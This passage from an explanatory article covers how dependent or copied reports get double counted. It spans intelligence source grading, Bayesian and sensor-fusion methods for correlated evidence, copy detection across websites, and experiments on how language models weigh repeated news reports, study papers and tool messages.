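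The officers largely agreed on the order of the grades. The correlation between two officers' rankings averaged 0.89 when Samet compared every pair, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But they disagreed about how much confidence each grade deserved. "Fairly reliable" meant a 40% chance of truth to one officer and 80% to another, and "possibly true" had the same range. Two officers can therefore agree that a C3 is worse than a B2, while one thinks the C3 claim is probably false and the other thinks it is probably true.

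### Newer experiments

Kelly and colleagues, including Mandel, tested 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Only 62% of the analysts were familiar with the grading scales. Each participant saw six letter-and-number grades with no report attached. For each grade, they rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with that grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. Both groups gave higher ratings when either the letter or the number was better.

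Kelly and colleagues, unlike Samet, found little sign that the number mattered more than the letter. Analysts rated E1 information as slightly more likely to be accurate than A5, but they showed no such difference in two other comparisons of this kind, and the public showed none in any of the three. When asked about trustworthiness, both groups tended to give the letter more weight. Kelly and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from Samet's because Samet's study used a concrete story about an attack.

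The labels may also have contributed. Samet's officers read grade 1 as "Confirmed by other sources", while the newer experiment used NATO's current label, "Completely credible". If the word "confirmed" gave the number its extra influence, an undetected copy would do more damage under the old label, because a report backed only by a copy of itself hasn't been confirmed. None of these experiments tested this directly.

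It is still unclear whether people judge a grade less consistently when its two halves conflict. In 2023 Mandel, Irwin and two colleagues found that analysts who judged the same grade twice gave more consistent answers when the halves agreed, as in A1 or E5, than when they clashed, as in A5 or E1. But agreeing grades attract ratings close to 0 or 100, and the study's measure of error automatically favoured such ratings. When Kelly and colleagues reanalysed the data from 57 participants with a different measure, the most consistent answers came from grades with a moderate mismatch, such as A3. Their own two experiments showed a similar pattern.

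These experiments show how people read and assign grades. They don't show whether reports graded 1 are true more often than reports graded 2, or how often the report that confirms a 1 is only a copy. In 1975, Samet raised the closely related problem of how to grade a highly improbable claim when a few sources confirm each other. None of his tasks tested this, and the officers in the attack task were told to assume that the grades were correct.

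### Criticisms and repairs

The oldest complaint about the grades is that their wording is vague, and Irwin and Mandel repeated it in 2019. In the army's descriptions, for example, C and D sources have both given valid information in the past, and the only difference is whether the grader's doubts are significant. Samet proposed replacing the letter and number with a single probability that the report is true, based on the source's record, any confirmation and everything else the grader knew. A reader who sees 70% does not have to guess what "probably" means. NATO analysts had argued in 1970 that numbers would also work across languages and in computer systems.

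American agencies had already struggled with uncertainty in finished intelligence. CIA's *ICs Struggle to Express* describes a January 1976 experiment in which the Defense Intelligence Agency used percentages in two of its product lines. For such numbers to be accurate, graders would have to learn from past results until about 70% of the reports they marked 70% proved true. Samet expected this to be difficult.

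A single probability would also hide a copy, just as B1 does. If the officer in the port example had raised the clerk's report from 81% to 92%, a reader couldn't tell that the extra 11 points came from the ally. The letter and number at least keep the source's record separate from the other evidence. Samet wanted services to keep that record too, but for managing how they collected information and for cases where they had no other evidence.

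A source can also keep a reliability grade after it has stopped being appropriate. A clerk who is an excellent source on shipping may know nothing about missiles, and his motives may change if somebody starts paying him by the report. The OSINTion's *Source Reliability Is Not a Property of the Source*, a newsletter for practitioners, argues that reliability depends on access and motive as well as past performance. Samet suggested grading a regular source separately for each kind of information it provides. Icard proposed replacing the code with nine categories that combine an honest, imprecise or dishonest source with true, indeterminate or false content. This would help a grader distinguish a liar from an honest person who repeats a lie, but the grader would still have nowhere to record that two reports have the same origin.

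Mandel and Irwin have proposed having several people grade the same report and combining their answers, which should reduce the effect of one grader's unusual reading of "fairly reliable". Combining grades would not reveal the port clerk's second sale, because every grader would see the same two reports and none would know about the clerk. Irwin and Mandel's earlier idea, a list of questions for graders, could help more if it included how each source got its information.

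There is still a good case for a simple code. Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* points out that an analyst who sees B2 knows at once that the source has a good record, that the claim fits other reporting and that nobody has independently confirmed it. Busy officers can assign such a grade quickly, whereas a form with twenty fields might allow more precision but be left mostly blank. Samet's results also suggest that readers will at least put the grades in roughly the same order.

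One extra field could hold the missing information about dependence. Whenever graders assigned a 1, they would use the field to identify the confirming report and record whether anyone had established where its information came from. If the confirmation later turned out to be a copy, an analyst could find every grade that had relied on it. But services often conceal their sources even from allies, so graders would often have to enter "unknown", and a grader who followed the army's wording strictly would then have to leave the report at 2.

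## How much evidence dependent reports carry

When two reports share an origin, the second may add no evidence, as much as a separate report would, or something in between. A grader who knows how the reports were produced can use probability theory to calculate the exact amount.

### Double counting in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

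odds after a report = odds before it × P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, so the odds are 1. A report then supports the claim, and reports of this kind are right 65% of the time whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, so the odds rise to about 1.86, which is a probability of 0.65.

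With two reports, A and B, the reader needs the probability of seeing both:

P(A and B if true) = P(A if true) × P(B if true, given A)

If B's information was gathered separately from A's, A doesn't affect the last factor, which is again 0.65. The matching factor for a false claim is 0.35, so B multiplies the odds by another 1.86. Three independent reports bring the odds to 1.86³, or about 6.4, which is a probability of 0.87.

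If B is a verbatim copy of A, it will match A whether or not the claim is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it does not change the odds. One report and two verbatim copies leave the probability at 0.65.

Double counting means using a likelihood ratio of 1.86 for a report whose true ratio is 1. A reader who does this with a report's nine reprints reaches odds of nearly 500 to 1, or 99.8%, when the evidence supports only 65%. The 65% figure assumes that editors are equally likely to reprint true and false claims. An editor who phones a laboratory before printing gathers new information, so that article adds evidence.

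### Reports that are partly dependent

Many related reports are partly independent. Suppose three journalists each interview the same port clerk about a ship's cargo. Each may mishear him, and the clerk may be wrong. Comparing the three articles helps expose a mishearing, but any mistake by the clerk will appear in all three.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a model with this structure. A claim is true or false, and two separate origins each get it right with probability a. Each origin then gives rise to three reports, and each report reverses the origin's answer with probability e. A report is right if neither step goes wrong or if both do:

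r = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The researchers held r, the probability that a single report is right, at 0.65 and varied the dependence δ, which is the correlation between two reports from one origin being right. At δ = 0, the origin is always right and each report garbles it 35% of the time. At δ = 0.3, the origin is right about 75% of the time and each report garbles it about 20% of the time. At δ = 1, the reports are always faithful and the origin is wrong 35% of the time. A single report is equally reliable in all these cases, but additional reports from the same origin can correct only the garbling, not the origin's errors.

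For three reports from one origin that all support the claim, the two probabilities in Bayes' rule are:

P(three yes if true) = a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³

P(three yes if false) = (1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³

At δ = 0.3 these are 0.387 and 0.135, so the likelihood ratio is 2.87 and the probability is 0.74. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 1.86, so dividing the logarithm of 2.87 by the logarithm of 1.86 gives the number of independent reports that would carry the same evidence, 1.702.

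| Dependence δ | Second report adds | Third report adds | Weight of all three | Probability from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.65 |

More reports from the same origin would hardly raise the probability. At δ = 0.3, even an unlimited number could not raise it above 0.75, because that is the chance that the origin itself is right. Three agreeing reports from the second origin would raise it to 0.89. If reports within a group disagree, two for the claim and one against count as exactly one report for it at any dependence below 1.

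Counting each origin once is therefore safe against copies but wasteful when the reports contain some new information. Shao and colleagues calculated the average squared error of several counting rules across all the patterns of reports that their model can produce. At δ = 0.3, using only the earliest report from each origin gave an error of 0.0235, while treating all six reports as independent gave 0.0092. At δ = 0.6 the order reversed, with 0.0117 for the earliest report and 0.0209 for all six. Giving each origin one vote, decided by the majority of its reports, beat both rules at both levels, with errors of 0.0052 and 0.0012. (Whether a language model benefits from an instruction to count each source once also depends on how it weighed the reports beforehand.)

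### A limit on large numbers of reports

The yes-or-no model becomes cumbersome for large groups, but there is a short formula for numerical estimates. It comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Suppose k reports each estimate the same quantity, their errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance v, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is v[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. The average of n independent estimates has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that the k dependent ones are worth:

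n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Ten reports with a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 are worth 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent reports. A hundred are worth 3.26, and the total can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.33. Clemen and Winkler called such upper bounds "remarkably low". An eleventh report from the same group would add about 0.05 to the value of the first ten, whereas a report with a separate origin would add 1.

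The formula is exact only under its own assumptions. For three reports, it gives the equivalent of 1.875 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.364 at 0.6, compared with 1.702 and 1.274 in the yes-or-no model. The difference is larger at the limit. At a correlation of 0.3, the formula's limit is 3.3 independent reports, while the yes-or-no model's ceiling of 0.75 corresponds to fewer than 1.8. Readers can rely on the general pattern of rapidly falling returns, but the figure of 3.3 does not hold for every kind of claim.

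### Many AI agents with one origin

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, applied this reasoning to systems that send one document to many AI agents and combine their answers. In a Sybil attack, a term from computer security, one participant uses many false identities. Bara's "epistemic Sybil" is a report that adds no information to the reports already received, even if it comes from a different agent in different words.

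In Bara's model, the document differs from the truth by an error with variance σ², and each agent's reading adds an error with variance ν². If the agents misread independently, the average of m readings has variance

σ² + ν²/m

More readings shrink only the second term. Clemen and Winkler's formula applies exactly here, where ρ = σ²/(σ² + ν²) is the document's share of the total error.

Agents that run on the same language model may also misread a document in the same way. If their reading errors have correlation γ, the variance is

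σ² + γν² + (1 − γ)ν²/m

and only the last term shrinks as agents are added.

To test this, Bara had a small language model read memos about the quarterly revenue of invented companies. Each memo gave one segment's revenue outright, a second as a percentage of the first and a third as growth over the previous quarter, so the model had to calculate the total. Bara then combined between 1 and 32 readings of a single memo for each of 300 companies. When Bara treated the readings as independent, the 95% intervals contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with one reading but only 26.3% of the time with 32. The extra readings made the intervals much narrower without making the estimates much more accurate.

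Correcting for the shared memo, but not for shared misreadings, kept the figure between 85.0% and 94.0%. Bara then corrected for shared misreadings too, using a γ of 0.72 estimated from 100 other companies, and the figure rose to between 94.0% and 95.3%. With these estimates, Clemen and Winkler's formula makes 32 readings worth about 1.2 independent ones, compared with 2.8 if the agents misread independently. Shared misreadings therefore remove most of the apparent benefit of using many agents. Bara added the second correction only after the first had fallen short. The experiment also used one small model and one kind of memo, so other systems may have a very different γ.

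With 16 readings of 16 separately generated memos, the calculation that assumed independence did as well as the one that tracked origins. Both intervals contained the truth 92.7% of the time, so the number of readings was not in itself the problem.

### When the dependence is unknown

A reader cannot in general tell from the text of reports alone whether they are dependent. Bara proves this with two identical reports, each known to be right 65% of the time. The probability that they are right is 0.65 if the second is a copy of the first and 0.78 if it is independent. A rule that uses only the text must give the same probability in both cases, so it must be off by at least 0.06 in one of them.

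Similar wording is a clue to copying, but Bara shows that it can be very misleading. Bara tested software that groups reports by the similarity of their stated reasoning and treats each group as one origin. Changing only the wording of four reports raised the average number of groups by 1.4, while changing the number of memos they were based on from one to four raised it by 0.04. Bara chose the wordings to stress the software, so the software may perform better on ordinary reports.

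#### Covariance intersection

Engineers who combine sensor readings face the same difficulty. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) describes vehicles that exchange estimates of where other cars and pedestrians are. Tracking which sensor supplied which information soon becomes impossible, and a car may receive an estimate that already includes its own, which is a form of circular reporting.

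Covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann proposed in 1997, avoids overconfidence without knowing the correlation. If two independent estimates have variances P₁ and P₂, the combined variance P follows from

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

Covariance intersection instead uses

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make P small. Because the two weights add up to 1, combining an estimate with a copy of itself changes nothing.

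The drawback is that the method may also ignore independent evidence. For a single quantity with variances of 1 and 4, the best choice is ω = 1, which keeps the first estimate and discards the second. The method is more useful when the estimates are precise about different quantities. Suppose one sensor locates a pedestrian with a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, while another does the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions. Assuming independence would give 0.9, which could be badly overconfident.

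Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, proved that no other method can guarantee a smaller bound for two estimates when nothing is known about their correlation. The proof does not cover three or more estimates, for which a better method may exist. *State Estimation* (2026), a paper on combining data, nevertheless criticises the method's results as pessimistic, describing it as treating all data as totally correlated. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) attributes the extra uncertainty to not knowing the correlation, and argues that the correlation is therefore worth measuring.

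For a single claim such as the water filter's 99%, the closest equivalent to covariance intersection is to keep the most reliable report and ignore the others. This protects a reader against any number of reprints, but it also discards a laboratory's independent test. It doesn't help if the most trusted report is overconfident, because covariance intersection is safe only when each estimate's stated variance is large enough.

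#### Finding copies by their shared errors

Another approach is to estimate which sites copy from which others. This is possible when the same sites make statements about many subjects, because their agreements and disagreements form a pattern. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) bases its method on the fact that a question usually has one true answer but many false ones. Two careful sites will often agree on the true answer without copying, but will rarely give the same false one. For this reason, the impossible date that the forged Niger papers shared with one of the Italian reports was a much stronger sign of a common origin than a correct date would have been.

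Suppose each site is wrong with probability ε, there are n equally likely false answers, and a copier takes a given answer from the other site with probability c. Two independent sites then give the same true answer with probability (1 − ε)² and the same false answer with probability ε²/n. If one copies from the other, the probabilities are:

P(same true answer) = c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)²

P(same false answer) = cε + (1 − c)ε²/n

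If two sources each answer wrongly 20% of the time when working independently (ε = 0.2), each question has 100 equally likely false answers (n = 100), and a copier copies 80% of its answers (c = 0.8), copying raises the probability of a shared true answer from 0.64 to 0.768 and that of a shared false answer from 0.0004 to about 0.16. Each shared true answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared false answer by 400, and each disagreement by 0.2. If the prior probability of copying is 20%, a single shared false answer raises it to 99%.

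The effect is so large because there are 100 possible errors. With only two possible false answers, a shared error would multiply the odds by about 8. Some errors, such as an outdated address or an obvious misspelling, are common even without copying. One version of the method allows for this.

Finding the copiers requires knowing which answers are false, but copiers can distort a vote on which answers are false. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating which answers are true and estimating which sites copy. In their example, five sites list the employers of five researchers. The first site is right about all five, but two sites copy from a third, and a simple vote gets three researchers wrong. The method initially also assigns a probability of 0.87 to copying between the first two sites, because they agree on three researchers. It then reduces the weight of suspected copies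 and repeats the vote. The new vote identifies those three shared answers as true, which lowers the probability to 0.18. The third, fourth and fifth sites share false answers and are still suspected of copying. The new vote gets four researchers right, and a version that also estimates each site's accuracy gets all five.

Dong and colleagues also tried the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who had written a book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple vote gave the correct authors for 71% of them, discounting copies raised this to 83%, and the best version reached 89%. Being copied often was no sign of accuracy, since a vote among only the ten most copied bookshops was right 58% of the time.

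The method can fail when sites agree on a false value but otherwise behave as if they were independent. In a simulation with 25 honest or careless sites, 1,000 false sites that copied everything from one another could not make the method accept any false value. Six false sites succeeded when they copied only half of their other answers. Four were enough when the site they copied from was accurate on every other subject, a case that resembles source laundering.

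### What a reader would need to know

Shao and colleagues could calculate exact answers because they set the probabilities themselves. Their prompts gave the language models the starting probability, the reliability of a report, the dependence between reports and a list of which reports shared an origin. Someone reading three articles about a water filter normally has none of this information.

A source's reliability is difficult to judge even before accounting for copies. The 65% in the examples applied equally to true and false claims, but a company may announce that its filter works whatever its tests found. In that case even the original press release has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence that the filter works. Correcting for copies would not help a reader who had overestimated the company's reliability from the start.

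Clemen and Winkler's formula also assumes that every pair of reports is equally dependent. In a real chain, two reprints of an agency story may be almost perfectly dependent, while a third report may be less so because its journalist also phoned the company. A reader would need a separate dependence figure for each pair, and news outlets don't publish these figures.

Even a complete record of who copied whom would not establish that reports are independent. Bara points out that reports with different recorded origins can still share a hidden cause, as when two surveys sample the same unrepresentative group. The Iraqi informants who told similar stories about mobile laboratories may have heard the same rumour. A language model asked only to paraphrase an article may correct or supplement it with something it learned in training. The paraphrase then has a second origin that a list of retrieved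 documents would not include.

A reader without these figures can still work out a range. If each article about the filter is right 65% of the time and three agree, the claim has a probability between 0.65 and 0.87, depending on how the articles got their information. If the reader learns that all three reprinted the press release, the probability is 0.65.

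## Experiments on models that read repeated reports

People often count dependent reports as separate evidence, even when they could work out the overlap. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants to guess how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers each produced an estimate. Participants saw the first estimate directly and heard about the other three from intermediaries. For one group, the intermediaries passed on the estimates unchanged. For the other, each intermediary passed on the average of its computer's estimate and the first computer's.

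Suppose the four estimates are 100, 60, 70 and 50, which average 70. The second group sees 100, 80, 85 and 75, which average 85, because the first estimate is now part of all four numbers. A participant can recover the originals by doubling each intermediary's number and subtracting 100. Enke and Zimmermann scored the guesses on a scale where 0 meant fully correcting for the overlap and 1 meant simply averaging the four numbers.

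The median score was 0.68 among the 47 participants who received the averaged reports and 0.05 among the 47 who received separate ones. Tripling the payment for accuracy barely changed the result, and participants did not improve over ten rounds. Participants also differed considerably, and a statistical model with two types of participant put about 17% close to 0 and the rest at around 0.79. In a simpler version of the task, the median score was 0. This fits Enke and Zimmermann's explanation that many people can correct for the overlap but do not notice it when they have many messages to deal with.

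### Reprints shown to a language model

The experiments on language models use other tasks, so their results are not directly comparable with the score of 0.68. The experiment closest to ordinary news reading is by Metales and colleagues, who had found near-copies of almost a fifth of the news articles they sampled. Their software joined the copied articles into 12,243 chains, of which 62% involved two outlets, 32% three to five, and 7% six or more. Many chains were probably longer in the full archive. Meeting three copies of a story is therefore fairly normal for a reader.

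For the main test, the researchers wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. They showed each claim to four models in reports from invented outlets and asked whether it was true. Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small models that the researchers ran on their own computers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro are Google's commercial models. Without any report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. The table gives the percentage each model accepted after reading reports.

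| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three wordings, three outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three copies and a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |

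The models had only the reports to go on, so accepting a claim was not in itself a mistake. Their acceptance rates were nearly the same for claims that the researchers had designated as true. The mistake was to accept a claim more readily after three reprints than after one report, as Llama 3.2 and phi4 clearly did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, an increase too small to rule out chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost every claim after a single report.

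Much of the effect came from the outlets' names. When all three copies carried the same name, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims, compared with 71% when the names differed. For phi4, repetition under one name raised acceptance from 21% to 62%, and different names raised it further to 90%. Counting outlets instead of articles helps when a website posts the same page three times, but it fails when many outlets run the same news agency story.

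Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sensitive to wording and accepted every claim when the three reports used different words. But different wording doesn't show that three reporters gathered the information separately, because an editor or another language model can quickly reword a single story.

According to the note in the last row, all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. A model that applied this correctly would treat three reprints like one report, so Gemini 2.5 Pro should have accepted about 64% of the claims. It accepted none, and it also stopped accepting the true claims about invented people. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning instead of using it to count sources. The warning lowered its confidence in both true and false claims because nothing else in the prompt could help it tell them apart.

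This result seems to look worse than it was because Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose between true and false, and it rejected claims it was unsure about. In another version of the test, which also allowed the answer "Unsure", the model gave that answer for 89% of the false claims after a single report and for all of them after three copies with the note. "Unsure" is a reasonable answer to one unconfirmed report about a stranger.

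Gemini 2.5 Pro also responded more to information that lowered its confidence than to information that might have raised it. A false note saying that three identical copies were independent had no clear effect, but a note saying that three differently worded reports were rewrites of one story cut acceptance from 100% to 36%. When given a table listing the original source of each copy, with no instructions for using it, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1% of the claims. For Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the table worked better than the note, lowering acceptance to 42% and 49%. Neither affected phi4.

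Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Prompt length doesn't explain phi4's drop, because it still accepted 93% of claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. Some of phi4's replies to ten copies were cut off before reaching a verdict, but excluding them only raises its acceptance rate from 50% to 61%.

Models were considerably less likely to accept false claims that contradicted facts they probably knew. For these claims, three copies raised acceptance from 7% to 24% for phi4, from 6% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 6% to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the models were similarly unlikely to accept correct updates to known facts. Conflict with its training may therefore lead a model to reject real news as well as false reports.

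### Repetition against a more trusted source

When reports disagree, a reader has to weigh how many there are against who made them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this with 13 models whose weights anyone can download. Each prompt contained two tables about a fictional person, building, company or similar subject. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between them. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each answer, first without sources and then with a source named above each table, and used the change to measure the sources' influence. They used 7,440 pairs of tables and presented each pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer based on its position.

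The models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 also tended to favour newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers. The source names were made up to represent whole types of source, and a real name could easily reverse the ranking. For example, Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* about atomic submarines.

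Repetition overturned the ranking. The researchers put one government table against information from social media, the least trusted type, and presented the social media information in three ways:

- Two different users each had their own copy of the table. This moved the average model's preference by 34 percentage points compared with a single copy, and all 13 models now favoured social media.
- One user's table appeared twice. The shift was 30 points, and again every model favoured social media.
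- Both users' names appeared above a single table. The shift was only 6 points, and the models kept their preference for the government.

Only the first and third arrangements add a second source, and it is nominally the same source in both. The models reacted strongly to the first arrangement but hardly to the third. Printing one user's table twice had nearly as strong an effect as the first arrangement, so the models were responding mainly to the repeated text. Even a repeated table with no source outweighed a single table with a named source.

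An instruction to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore retrained one of the smallest models, Gemma-3-4B. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a teacher, recorded its answers to prompts without repetition, and trained the other copy to give the same answers when a table appeared twice. The training minimised

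0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

where D measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. The first term keeps the model's existing preferences between sources, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when it sees a repeat.

The retrained model was also told to consider credibility. In conflicts between a government source and an unnamed one, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, a reduction of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. Its training examples had featured only newspapers and private individuals, so it had learned more than a rule about those types of source. The result comes from one small model and exact repeats in neat tables. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicates would have worked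 just as well in their setting. Retraining would be more useful where copies are harder to find, but they did not test it there.

### Two papers from one clinical trial

In medicine, one trial often leads to several papers. The first may report the main result, and later ones may cover side effects, particular groups of patients or a longer follow-up. These later papers can contain new information, but they describe the same patients, so if chance or a design flaw distorted the first result, it may have distorted the later ones too.

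Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models take into account that different papers can draw on the same study. One case concerned the claim that the drug erenumab makes migraines less frequent. The model started with the main paper from a trial called STRIVE. The researchers then had two more papers to add, a later analysis of STRIVE and the main paper from a separate trial, ARISE.

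Krishna and colleagues gave the model two tasks in separate conversations. In the recognition task, it received both additional papers and had to pick the one from an independent trial. In the evidence task, it received the original paper and one of the additional papers, judged the claim, and marked whether the additional paper was independent corroboration. They relied on this mark rather than the model's numerical confidence, because a later paper from the same trial can legitimately raise confidence a little.

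OpenAI's GPT-5.5 picked the right paper in all ten recognition attempts for erenumab. In the evidence task, it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts. It gave the same results for an asthma drug and for a kidney disease treatment. Across nine cases, it correctly handled an exact repeat or an uninformative addition in all 45 attempts, so it did not mishandle repetition in general. GPT-5.5 could recognise a shared trial when asked about it, but did not take the overlap into account when the question was about the drug. The recognition task was also considerably easier because it specified what to look for.

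In two later cases, on HIV and lung cancer, the researchers labelled each paper with its study and instructed the models to combine the evidence by trial. GPT-5.5's over-crediting fell from four attempts in five to none in both cases, and it still counted the separate trial in every attempt. The researchers added the labels and the instruction together, so the experiment cannot show which of them reduced the error. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, over-credited the second paper in all five attempts with or without the labels and instruction. A third, Ministral-3-8B, improved from five errors in five attempts to none in the lung cancer case, but its answers in the HIV case were unusable because they broke the required format.

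Only five of the study's 14 clinical claims tested the shared-trial error on its own. Most tested other skills, such as noticing that a trial had enrolled the wrong kind of patient. Asking a model the same question five times shows whether its answer is stable, but not whether it would make the same error about another drug. The results show that a capable model can make this error consistently, but they don't show how often it happens across medicine.

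### Experiments in which repeats add little

Other researchers have found that models largely ignore repetition. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine models arithmetic problems together with a wrong answer that appeared to come from a calculator or similar tool. In one example, the problem was 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, and the calculator's answer was given as 137. They repeated the same message two, four or eight times and measured how far it moved the model from the right answer towards the wrong one, using the change in the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale, the effects of independent messages of equal strength would add up.

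Repeating a message added little to the shift in a model's answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, one message shifted the answer by 15.5 and eight shifted it by 14.9. Gemma-4-E4B had the largest increase, from 22.6 to 28.6. Among the other eight models, eight messages moved the answer at most 12% further than one did, and for four of those models they moved it less. If the models had treated the repeats as independent, the shift would have been eight times as large.

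Kawada and Kellis also combined a tool's message with a statement from the user. This second, distinct message moved the models, but the two together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. The shortfall grew with the strength of the first message, by 39% to 71% of the shift that message caused, depending on the model. The models therefore largely discounted exact repeats, which was correct, but they also gave less than full weight to messages from different sources.

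Discounting the repeats did not protect the models from the original error, because the first message had already caused nearly all of the shift toward the wrong answer. A shift of 15.5 in log-odds multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong answer by more than five million.

The results in *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) are more mixed. The researchers wrote 800 fictional claims in fields such as medicine and agriculture and stored the evidence in a network of linked records. A single study could be connected to a claim by several paths, for example through a table entry, a result and a written conclusion. The researchers compared one path from one study, five paths from one study and five paths from five studies. The two five-path versions worded the evidence identically and differed only in the labels identifying the studies. The table shows the average probability, in percent,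 that each model gave to the claim.

| Model | One path, one study | Five paths, one study | Five paths, five studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5 | 95.0 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0 | 83.2 | 89.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2 | 71.7 | 79.6 |

An ideal reader would give the same probability in the first two columns and a higher one in the third. Qwen3-4B made the classic error of treating five paths from one study almost like five studies. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini came closer to the ideal, although they gave slightly lower probabilities with extra paths from the same study than with a single path. Qwen3-1.7B gave 90% in every case, so the fact that repetition didn't change its answer isn't evidence of good judgment.

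A model's stated probability also did not always match its count of the sources. When there were five paths from one study, Qwen3-8B answered that five studies supported the claim, but it gave the claim a lower probability than when there was a single path. An experimenter who asked only for the count would have concluded that the model was badly misled.

The results changed when the evidence conflicted. Wang and colleagues paired one supporting study with one opposing study, then gave the supporting study four more paths. Qwen3-1.7B, which had seemed unaffected by repetition in the earlier test, now judged the claim supported 69 percentage points more often. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini gave the same verdicts as before, but their stated probabilities rose by about 5 points, whereas repetition without an opposing study had lowered them. Qwen3-4B, the model most affected in the earlier test, changed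 little.

In another test, the models explored the network themselves in at most six steps. When the supporting study had five paths instead of one, the share of steps spent on evidence already seen rose by 6 to 39 percentage points across all four models. Random exploration would probably produce some increase too, because five of the six paths now led to the same study. Qwen3-8B became more accurate, while GPT-5-mini found the available studies less often and its accuracy fell by 62 points. Repetition can therefore mislead a searching model by using up the steps it needs to find the opposing study, even if it doesn't affect how the model weighs evidence.

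Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with rewards for correct verdicts and for finding separate studies, and penalties for returning to the same one. On the fictional claims, its accuracy rose by 41 points and its repeat visits fell by 37 points. But it stopped searching earlier and missed more of the available studies, and its accuracy on real scientific claims fell by nearly 4 points. Training did not change how it weighed the evidence it was given. When the researchers gave it five paths from one study instead of having it search, its stated probability rose by 7.4 points, compared with 7.5 before training. Merging the duplicate paths before the model saw them reduced this rise to almost nothing.

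### Why the results differ

The choice of model cannot explain the disagreement by itself, because versions of the same model behaved differently in different experiments. Qwen3-4B barely reacted to eight identical calculator messages, became more confident after five paths from one study, and credited a second paper from the same trial every time. Llama 3.2 accepted no claims when Metales and colleagues repeated a report under one outlet's name, but it preferred a social media user's table to the government's table when Schuster and colleagues repeated the user's table.

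The presence of an opposing claim may explain the change in Llama 3.2. Metales and colleagues asked about one claim at a time, so the model could reject it without accepting another. Schuster and colleagues made the models choose between two versions and gave them little basis for choosing besides the sources and the number of tables. *GraphEcho* supports this explanation, since adding an opposing study made three of its four models (all but Qwen3-4B) more sensitive to repetition. The calculator tests also involved a kind of conflict between the message and the model's own calculation, but the models could in principle work out the answer themselves.

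A model that is almost certain after one calculator message has little reason to become more confident when the message appears again. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of news claims after one report and 100% after three. Llama 3.2 accepted only 6% after one report, so repetition could raise its rate much further. If repeats have little effect, the model may recognise copies, or it may have trusted the first report completely. Testing the same repeats with a source that the model only half believes would help distinguish these explanations.

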